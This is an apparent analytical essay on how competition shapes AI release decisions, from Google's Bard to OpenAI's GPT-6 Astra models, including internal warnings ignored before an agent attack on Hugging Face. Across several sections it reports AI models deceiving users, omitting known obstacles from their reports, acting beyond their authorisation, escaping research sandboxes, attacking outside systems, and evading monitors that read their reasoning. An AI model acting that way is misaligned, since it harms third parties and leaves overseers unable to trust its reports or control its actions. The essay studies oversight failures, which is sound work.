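This is the best-documented case, and it supports two of the three claims. ChatGPT clearly hurried Google, though Bloomberg did not report that Google had abandoned an earlier launch date. Google also relaxed its safety standards, since Gennai named a lower score for fairness in the same month as the code red. She may have had good reasons, but nobody seems to dispute that the standard was lowered.

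Bloomberg did not identify anyone hurt by following Bard's advice. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. If they were right, a delay might have left the public using a less safe chatbot, though Google could have made the same argument for almost any launch.

### OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025

Three years later, it was OpenAI that raised the alarm. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which cites people familiar with the matter. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

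The strongest evidence that competition moved the date comes from a Verge report published before the launch, which techyes mirrors. The reporter had heard that OpenAI originally planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December, but moved the release up to the 9th because of pressure from competitors. OpenAI released it on the 11th, two days later than the report predicted. If the original date was in December, the release moved forward by at most 20 days.

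OpenAI denied the connection. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week" (Kahn, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, 2025). She said OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and colleagues added that some customers had been testing it for several weeks. Executives also told reporters it would be wrong to see the model as a response to Gemini 3 (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

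Simo may well have been right about the code red. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had already written in the memo that a new reasoning model was due the following week, so OpenAI had apparently chosen the date before he declared the emergency. But Gemini 3 had come out two weeks before the memo and could still have influenced the choice. The months of development don't rule this out, because a company can build a model at its own pace and then pick the launch day in response to a rival. An anonymous source and named executives disagree about the date, and the executives had a reason to deny the story. The source's accurate forecast makes the Verge report more believable but doesn't prove the motive.

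The Wall Street Journal covered the memo in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). In the longer text reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), people familiar with the matter said some employees had wanted to postpone GPT-5.2 to have "more time to make it better", but executives overruled them. "Better" could mean safer, but it could also mean faster or more accurate, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI cut safety work.

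OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with known faults. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, the quicker version, avoided prohibited answers in 87.8% of cases in a jailbreak test, down from 97.6% for its predecessor. OpenAI blamed some of the failures on grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. When testers asked GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower version, about images they had removed and gave it strict instructions on the form of the answer, it failed in 88.8% of cases, up from 34.3%.

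Other results improved. The rate of deceptive answers in a sample of real use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored much better on mental health. A later launch might have given engineers time to fix the jailbreak fault, but new models often improve in some respects and get worse in others, even without a deadline. Simo said OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols.

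A lawsuit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut was filed on the day GPT-5.2 launched. It concerned earlier conversations with ChatGPT, so GPT-5.2 could not have caused the deaths.

Competition may have affected safety more through Altman's instructions than through the release date. In his memo, he called for "better use of user signals", which include people's choices between two answers, and said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on such signals, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make a model unsafe. GPT-4o became notorious for flattering its users. OpenAI said it had since limited the influence of user feedback in training and balanced it with expert review and extensive testing. Optimising for votes could lead to flattery on any release schedule, so looking only at launch dates would miss this problem.

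The code red also delayed some products. Altman told staff to put off work on advertising and autonomous agents, and to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks. Agents arguably raise harder safety questions than a better chatbot does, so Google's success may have slowed one of OpenAI's riskier projects.

OpenAI has made similar declarations at other times, for both safety and commercial reasons. Mark Chen told Bloomberg (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025) that the company used them to focus staff on one goal. It had declared a lesser "code orange" that spring to deal with ChatGPT's flattery, and another in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth.

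### Launch dates in 2026

Launch dates are public and often fall close together. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian news report, lists OpenAI's releases after GPT-5.2 as GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking in March, GPT-5.5 in April, the GPT-5.6 models in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and several smaller Flash models before starting its Gemini 4 series in the autumn. Anthropic's launches included Claude Opus 4.6, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

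The table lists pairs of launches by different companies within two days of each other. The November dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Launches | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Same day |
| 1 and 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 2 days |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 and new OpenAI models | Same day |
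| 9 and 10 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 day |
| 17 and 18 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 1 day |

Anthropic and OpenAI announced new models in September, ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* (Campbell, 2026) covered the announcements under the line "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier."

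Five close pairs look suspicious, but companies that launch this often will sometimes coincide by chance. Suppose two companies each launch eight models a year on random days. That gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of launches. In each pair, the second launch has five chances in 365 of falling within two days of the first: the same day, either of the two days before, or either of the two after. The expected number of close pairs is therefore:

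8 × 8 × 5 / 365 ≈ 0.9

At that rate, two companies would have at least one close pair in about 58% of years. Three companies form three pairings, so the expected number of close pairs rises to about 2.6 a year. If the pairs were independent, chance would produce five or more in roughly 13% of years, so a year like that would be a little unusual but far from proof of a race.

The result also depends on what counts as a launch. Amar Ujala counts 14 models from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic and 11 from Google between the start of the year and 18 November. With those figures, chance alone would produce about seven close pairs. But the newspaper counts models released together as separate launches, which would also increase the number of observed pairs. Choosing a definition after noticing the coincidences can make them look more or less surprising.

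The release date of Gemini 4 Carbon is uncertain. 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report published on 2 November, said the model had already been out for several days, while TecAdmin dates its release to 10 November. Google may have given some users early access. Without the pair of launches that includes Gemini 4 Carbon, four pairs remain, and chance would produce at least four in about 27% of years.

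The two same-day launches by OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to dismiss as coincidence. If each company made eight launches a year, only on weekdays, chance would produce two or more shared days in about one year out of 40. It is reasonable to suspect that the timing was deliberate, though this calculation uses the two companies and the measure that make the overlap look most striking.

### Why a moved date need not mean less testing

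Suppose a company finishes testing a model on 1 September and plans to launch it on the 10th, using the time between to prepare its advertising. A rival launches on the 3rd, so the company launches on the 4th, six days early, without skipping any tests. If testers had needed until the 10th, the earlier launch would have cut six days from their testing. Outsiders would see the same launch dates in both cases.

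GPT-6.2 Astra may have been ready early. The Chinese report described a user's bill on which the unreleased model accounted for 19.8% of calls, more than two weeks before its launch on 17 November. If the bill was genuine, OpenAI had a working version before Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In that case, Anthropic's launch could still have influenced the release date, but it couldn't have prompted OpenAI to build the model. The report may be unreliable, since it wrongly expected Anthropic's next models to be numbered 5.5.

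A company without a suitable model can't respond quickly to a rival's launch. After Fable 5.1 and Astra came out in early September, Google's users were still waiting for a new flagship, according to TechRadar's *'Here's another few Flash models'*. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October. A rival's launch can also delay a release if a company would rather wait than share press coverage, which may give testers more time.

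Companies still have a commercial reason to care about a difference of a few days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on a leading index of model performance soon after its release. When the lead changes so quickly, a company that waits a month to release its model may never rank first with it.

### Money, computing power and events

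Rivals are only one influence on a launch date. The Verge noted that OpenAI's planned dates often shift because of development problems or a shortage of server capacity, as well as rivals' announcements. Developers may also want to launch at a conference they scheduled months in advance. Two companies could launch close together without reacting to each other because they have similar training schedules, get new chips at about the same time, and both want to avoid public holidays.

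Fundraising is harder to separate from competition. By December 2025 OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips, and the Wall Street Journal warned that the company might be unable to pay if rivals kept gaining ground. Fortune also noted that it needed to raise $100 billion. Google's Gemini 3 threatened OpenAI partly because investors could see it. An executive who brought a launch forward to reassure investors might truthfully say she was not responding to Google, even if Gemini 3 was what had worried them.

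OpenAI's planned share listing adds a similar pressure. The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company* put the expected valuation at around $850 billion. A strong new model would help justify that price, but a serious accident shortly before the sale could wreck it, so managers have reasons both to hurry and to wait. In August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back work on Astra after the Hugging Face attack, Altman told TIME that getting safety right was "more important than any company’s momentum", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. OpenAI had spent part of the summer slowing Astra down, although its release on 3 September, two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, looks like part of a race.

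## When safety objections stopped a release and when they did not

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o although some of its own testers thought the model behaved oddly. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within weeks, because of how the model behaved in tests. Both objections were about how the model treated its users, not about a dangerous capability such as hacking. Between these two decisions, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a powerful model but limited who could use it.

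### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly retrained GPT-4o to make it more helpful and pleasant to use. This update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of good advice. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

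Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and asked in-house experts to talk to the model, an exercise it calls "vibe checks". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The automated tests looked good and the users liked the model. Some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in the launch process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

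OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back based on those impressions alone. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated scores and A/B tests overrule the experts. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, was more sympathetic, pointing out that odd models are common during development, that testers often struggle to say what is wrong with one, and that a company may have hundreds of signals to check before a release. If each of 100 independent checks has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. A company that stopped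 for every alarm would therefore hardly ever release a model.

The favourable A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, which were also among the things the test measured. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in such a test. The experts were the only people checking whether the approval was deserved, so their complaint, though vague, should have carried more weight.

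OpenAI staff gave different accounts of the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and Joanne Jang, head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. The brief treats the missing sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update too early.

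OpenAI had little to lose by waiting. Its customers already had a working version of GPT-4o, and the company expected the change to be so subtle that it did not proactively announce it. Launch pressure therefore explains the decision to release this update less well than it explains GPT-4o's original release. The managers apparently believed the quantitative evidence.

OpenAI responded by promising to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Until then, it had used its tests of deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. The Safety Advisory Group was unlikely to have caught the problem, since flattery is much less serious than what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

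### Two restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic itself objected to a general release, so there was no public dispute between safety staff and management.

OpenAI chose differently that month. It opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for security work, to thousands of developers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. It was more cautious with the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which began as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. The two companies may have disagreed about how much access defenders need, or their models may have differed in strength.

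Mythos Preview is also the only case here in which an outsider reportedly objected to wider access. According to Claw Times, the White House opposed giving the model to more companies because it was concerned about cybersecurity and about extra demand interfering with the government's own use. The account deserves caution because it is third-hand: Claw Times is a news aggregator, and it was relaying a Wall Street Journal report by way of The Verge.

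The restrictions on GPT-6 Astra were based on a published threshold. The release came less than four weeks after OpenAI first warned about the Critical level, so the finding delayed the launch by at most that long. The evidence for the finding was strong. OpenAI reported that Astra, besides attacking a hardened browser, found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

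Crossing the threshold obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, but whether they were strong enough was still a matter of judgment. OpenAI concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and cited Astra's obedience in tests. For example, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal to let it take an action. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* noted that in AISI's simulations, Astra was more likely than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the target relies on. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect a direct refusal but still take unauthorised actions when no reviewer is there to block them.

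Axios reported that OpenAI opened Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days. OpenAI also made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky. This had a commercial cost that was hard to measure. Constellation Research observed in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the company's pace of releases had fallen behind its rivals'.

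### Whether restrictions serve the company

A restricted release can suit a developer for reasons unrelated to safety. Saying that a model is too dangerous for the public also advertises how capable it is. Serving a few dozen partners takes much less computing power than serving everyone, so a company that is short of chips could restrict a release for that reason and say it did so for safety.

The suspicion about computing power is plausible for Mythos Preview, since the White House's reported concern about demand suggests that capacity was limited. It doesn't fit Astra well, because OpenAI planned to open the general model to all paying customers within days and restricted only the most advanced cyber functions, which few of them would have used. OpenAI also used computing power to run extra monitoring on every customer's agents.

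Marketing is harder to rule out as a motive, because a company would describe a dangerous model in much the same words whether it was worried or boasting. The best check is evidence from people who gain nothing from the publicity, and AISI's results on Astra suggest that the danger was more than a sales pitch. A restriction can also be good policy even when it brings good publicity.

Outsiders could learn more about why a developer restricted a model from how the restriction ends. If the developer opens the model to everyone soon after getting new chips, with the same safeguards as before, a chip shortage was probably the main reason. If it has chips to spare but waits for better filters, it was probably worried about misuse.

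### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had expected the model to handle longer and more complicated jobs in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, with less human help. The Wall Street Journal had the fullest account. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a similar report from The New York Times.

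Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, which is unusual in these cases. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also fell short in how it told users about its work. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Mint also reports that the model continued projects without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe.

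Some of this trespassing was a side effect of making OpenAI's models more persistent. The company had been trying to reduce what Jain called "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult. If a user asks an agent to update a spreadsheet and the file is locked, a lazy agent stops, while a persistent one may look for another account that can open the file, without asking the user first.

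The decision was based on a "bar" for good behaviour rather than on a capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework. It looks like the kind of decision OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update, when it said that deception and unreliability could block a launch. Unlike the testers in 2025, who had only a feeling, the safety staff this time had test results that compared the model with the one already on sale.

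Timing may also have mattered. The pause after the 20 September incident, which involved a different model, meant that OpenAI probably could not have started retraining GPT-6.1 Astra before October, the month of its planned release. With three spare weeks, the company might have tried to repair the model first.

OpenAI kept releasing models from the same family. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether that model deceives users and respects warnings. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. OpenAI had planned to launch a new Astra in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than intended.

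GPT-6.2 Astra makes OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra look less firm. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An agent might say that a program is finished without mentioning that one part doesn't work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls a related problem "blocker deception". This is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier.

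OpenAI may have had a good reason for the different result. The passages that thezvi quotes compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with GPT-6.1, which could have been much worse than either. The company also expanded its monitoring and limited the least restrictive version to a small approved group. But GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores from a model that is better at spotting tests mean OpenAI is losing ground.

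By then OpenAI also had stronger commercial reasons not to delay. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nobody has shown that this influenced the decision, and no safety employee is known to have objected to the release.

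### Training pauses

Pausing training is more drastic than holding back a finished model because it also delays every later model. On 20 July, OpenAI began its pauses by shutting down a service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some work later restarted under tighter controls. OpenAI stressed that its two-week pause in reinforcement learning was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

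The September pause was shorter but broader, since it also covered evaluations and internal use of the most capable models with tools. Mint reported that monitors raised the alarm 15 minutes after the model got out, but that OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run. Staff therefore broke the 30-minute limit for checking alarms that OpenAI had described in August, unless they first checked the alarm in time and wrongly dismissed it.

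OpenAI had agents try to break out of its research systems. They found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them reach the live internet, and the company made repairs before restarting training on 1 October. It found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could reasonably have believed that training was still on hold.

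The table below sets these pauses beside Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments and its separate six-week delay to pretraining.

| Pause | Length | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | Ended in August |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Ended |
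| OpenAI: some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic: changes to production training environments | About a month from April | Ended |
| Anthropic: pretraining of new models | Six weeks | Apparently ended |

The main pauses all ended, and OpenAI decided for itself when its repairs were good enough.

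### Why some objections succeeded

The table below compares the five releases. For most of them, the public doesn't know who made the final decision. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, for instance, refers to the decision-makers only as "we".

| Release | Objection and evidence | Published threshold | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers, from impressions | None for flattery | Low | Released, then withdrawn within days |
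| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic itself, over cyber risk | Unclear | Lost sales, but less demand for chips | Selected partners only |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI itself, after the model built working attacks | Critical cyber level | High | Delayed, then released with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety staff, from tests of scope and honesty | None for these faults | Moderate | Shelved |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | No known objector, though tests found more omissions | Critical cyber level | High | Released with limits |

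A simple calculation helps to sort out the possible reasons. A company that counts only its own losses should delay a release if

p × H > D

where p is the chance that the delay would prevent a serious failure, H is what that failure would cost the company, and D is the cost of the delay. If the delay costs $50 million and the failure would cost $1 billion, the company should wait whenever p is above 5%. The figures are invented, and real managers rarely have numbers this neat, but an objection can succeed by changing any of the three.

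Managers find it easier to believe in a danger when a test has produced a number, and the contrast between the GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra fits this well. But measuring a fault doesn't always stop a release. OpenAI measured the omissions in GPT-6.2 Astra's reports and released it anyway, and Google overrode a formal risk evaluation by its own reviewers to launch Bard in 2023. Even the Critical threshold only delayed Astra. Managers seem certain to take an objection seriously when it comes with a number, but what happens next depends on whether the company has already decided what it must do in response to that number.

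When the evidence is unclear, managers have to make an assumption about p, so it matters where they place the burden of proof. With the GPT-4o update, OpenAI asked whether the testers had shown enough to justify holding it back. In August 2026 it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a danger. It also kept its largest training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A model with inconclusive test results would have been released under the first approach but held back under the second.

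Who had the burden of proof probably explains more of the cases than any threshold does, though this explanation is partly circular. Managers who already fear a model will demand proof that it is safe, so the burden of proof may follow from their decision as much as cause it. OpenAI hasn't settled on one approach. It has promised to slow or stop "whenever we find that proceeding would pose an unacceptable safety risk", which requires someone to find the risk first. If the company had to prove that GPT-6.2 Astra was safe, the model's greater awareness of being tested should have made that proof harder to accept.

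A recent public incident raises H, the cost of failure, because regulators, customers and courts forgive a second failure less easily. If H in the example rises to $2.5 billion, the company should wait whenever the chance of failure is above 2%. All of OpenAI's training pauses and both of its Astra delays came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training even though Astra had taken no part in the attack, as one would expect if the incident had changed the company's general attitude to risk.

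However, in the same few weeks Astra also turned out to be far better at hacking than earlier models, so OpenAI might have slowed down without any incident. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the attack, which shows that developers can act without an incident. An incident's effect may also wear off, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about four months later despite the fault in its reporting.

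The cost of waiting, D, falls when a company can sell something nearly as good. If the delay in the example costs only $10 million, the company should wait whenever the risk is above 1%. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company had released two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before. Customers still had these models, so the cancellation only deprived them of an improvement they had never used. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, it had only the clearly weaker GPT-5.6 Sol to offer, and it released the new model within a month.

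The GPT-4o update does not fit this explanation well. OpenAI had an almost perfect substitute in the old version, which was already running, but it launched the new one anyway. The launch may have seemed safe partly because the old version made it easy to reverse. A manager who knows she can restore the old model in a day has less reason to listen to a tester who can't quite say what is wrong. But people had already talked to the flattering version for several days, some of them about their health or relationships, and OpenAI could not take back the advice the model had given them.

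## What happens to a warning raised inside the company

Managers can weigh a warning only if it reaches them in a form they understand. A warning has to pass through six stages: someone notices a problem, reports it, gets a colleague to understand it, reaches a person with authority, gets a decision, and learns the outcome. The last stage is easy to forget, but an employee who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or lost the report.

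If each stage works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the warning has a 0.9^6, or about 53%, chance of getting through all six. A second attempt by a separate route raises the chance that at least one succeeds to about 78%, which is a good argument for a hotline. The gain is much smaller if reports to the hotline go to the same executive who dismissed the first email.

### Two employees write to executives

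Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time, according to a New York Times report republished by DT Next. The Times had seen messages from the exchange. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

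This warning got through most of the stages but failed at the decision. The employees noticed a gap, reported it to people who could act, and received an answer. The executives apparently gave the release schedule as their reason for the decision, which makes this unusually direct evidence of launch pressure. It is harder to judge whether they understood the concern. A complaint about missing monitoring doesn't describe a particular accident, so a busy executive may find it hard to picture what could go wrong.

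The two also told the newspaper that colleagues had been raising concerns about model testing for months, and that each time managers dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for safety issues. He said OpenAI had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the reply the newspaper printed, he did not dispute the exchange of emails.

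The Times article does not date the emails, name the executives or the tests, or describe the monitoring that the employees wanted. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the article. The exchange probably took place, but nobody outside the company can yet say how closely it concerned the tests that led to the attack.

Outside researchers who reported security flaws had similar trouble. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. In September another group's report sat in the official bug programme until one of its researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded quickly. A reporting channel is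 poor if it works only for people with friends inside the company, but this one was for outsiders, and OpenAI may treat its own staff better.

### What staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes warnings that mostly failed at earlier stages. It reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have been. The attack began on 11 July, more than six weeks later. OpenAI has not disclosed whom, if anyone, the team told, so the team may have told no one or reported it to someone who did nothing.

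The next chance came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The test was supposed to make models hack, so the staff may have taken signs of hacking to mean it was going well.

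Another alert came on 5 July, after the agents had knocked out an internal software service. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses the agents had found. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the leaders in charge still did not know that the message board existed or understand what communication between agents meant. The responders on 27 June had known about the board, but about a week later that knowledge had not reached the leaders. Testing resumed on 7 July.

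| Date in 2026 | Warning sign | Response | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents misused Hugging Face accounts | None reported at the time | Noticing |
| Late May | A team saw the message board and forbidden internet access | Unclear | Reporting, understanding or reaching someone with authority |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff let the test run | Decision |
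| 5 July | Agents had taken over an internal service | Staff repaired it and resumed testing | Understanding |

Months later, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, uncovered the full extent of the activity on 13 May. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes his evidence that agents took over two user accounts and probed the site. He found no sign that they broke in that day. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event. OpenAI's August report did mention a stolen credential, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further than that report described.

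OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", the wording that Metz and Stone quoted. In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", which comes closer to admitting fault.

### Whether more monitoring would have prevented the attack

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack. If the two employees were asking for similar monitoring of these tests, they had found a gap that the company had a tool to fill.

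However, the monitors that raised the alarm in time in OpenAI's replay of the attack were a later, improved version, and those available in spring might have missed more. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff received one and let the test continue. If better monitors had a 90% chance of raising the alarm and staff then had a 50% chance of stopping the test in time, the chance of preventing the attack would have been 45%. These figures are invented, but the chance that staff act on an alarm matters as much as the chance that monitors raise it.

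Nobody has therefore established that the employees' proposal would have prevented the attack, but it was still worth adopting. Extending a tool that OpenAI already used would have taken computing power and perhaps caused some delay, and the company didn't need to foresee this particular attack to see why it should monitor powerful models while they practise hacking.

OpenAI has since required monitoring of all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The rules on stopping a run may be the most valuable, because staff were slow to halt the run after the September escape.

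### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case of ignored warnings in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets, which let hot gas escape.

Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights, although the design was supposed to prevent this. Each time, the shuttle had come home safely. The engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think it would stay within safe limits, and approved the next flight. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts a departure from what it once expected because nothing terrible has followed.

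On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection. Vaughan found that the participants had mostly followed NASA's rules, and that years of schedule pressure and of accepting damage to the boosters had shaped what they considered a normal risk. She disagreed with the many people who had concluded that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

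The idea fits OpenAI's decision of 27 June fairly well. Models often cheat on tests, and staff had presumably seen many harmless examples, so one more model breaking the rules of an exercise may not have seemed a reason to stop it.

Normalisation fits the rest of the story less well. It requires a group that sees the same problem repeatedly and comes to accept it, but OpenAI's incident leaders in July apparently had not heard about the message board, even though colleagues had. If the Times account is accurate, the executives openly put the schedule first in their reply to the two employees, which is closer to the popular explanation of Challenger than to Vaughan's.

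### What nuclear power and aviation add

One way dangerous industries act on problems faster is to let the person who sees the danger stop the work. US Department of Energy rules give contractors' employees that right at the department's nuclear sites when they find a serious hazard to workers. An airline captain has the final say over a flight and can refuse to take off.

An on-call engineer at an AI company could have the same authority over a test. Stopping a test wrongly wastes some computing time, while letting a dangerous one run can harm another company, so the engineer should not have to prove the danger first. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts comes close to this, but it wouldn't have helped the two employees, because they were objecting to a gap in the company's general practice and had no alert to respond to.

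Aviation also protects people who report mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers describe errors and near misses, and NASA removes their names. The regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, although the protection excludes crimes and accidents. Because reports from many airlines go to one place, analysts can spot patterns that a single airline might dismiss as isolated events.

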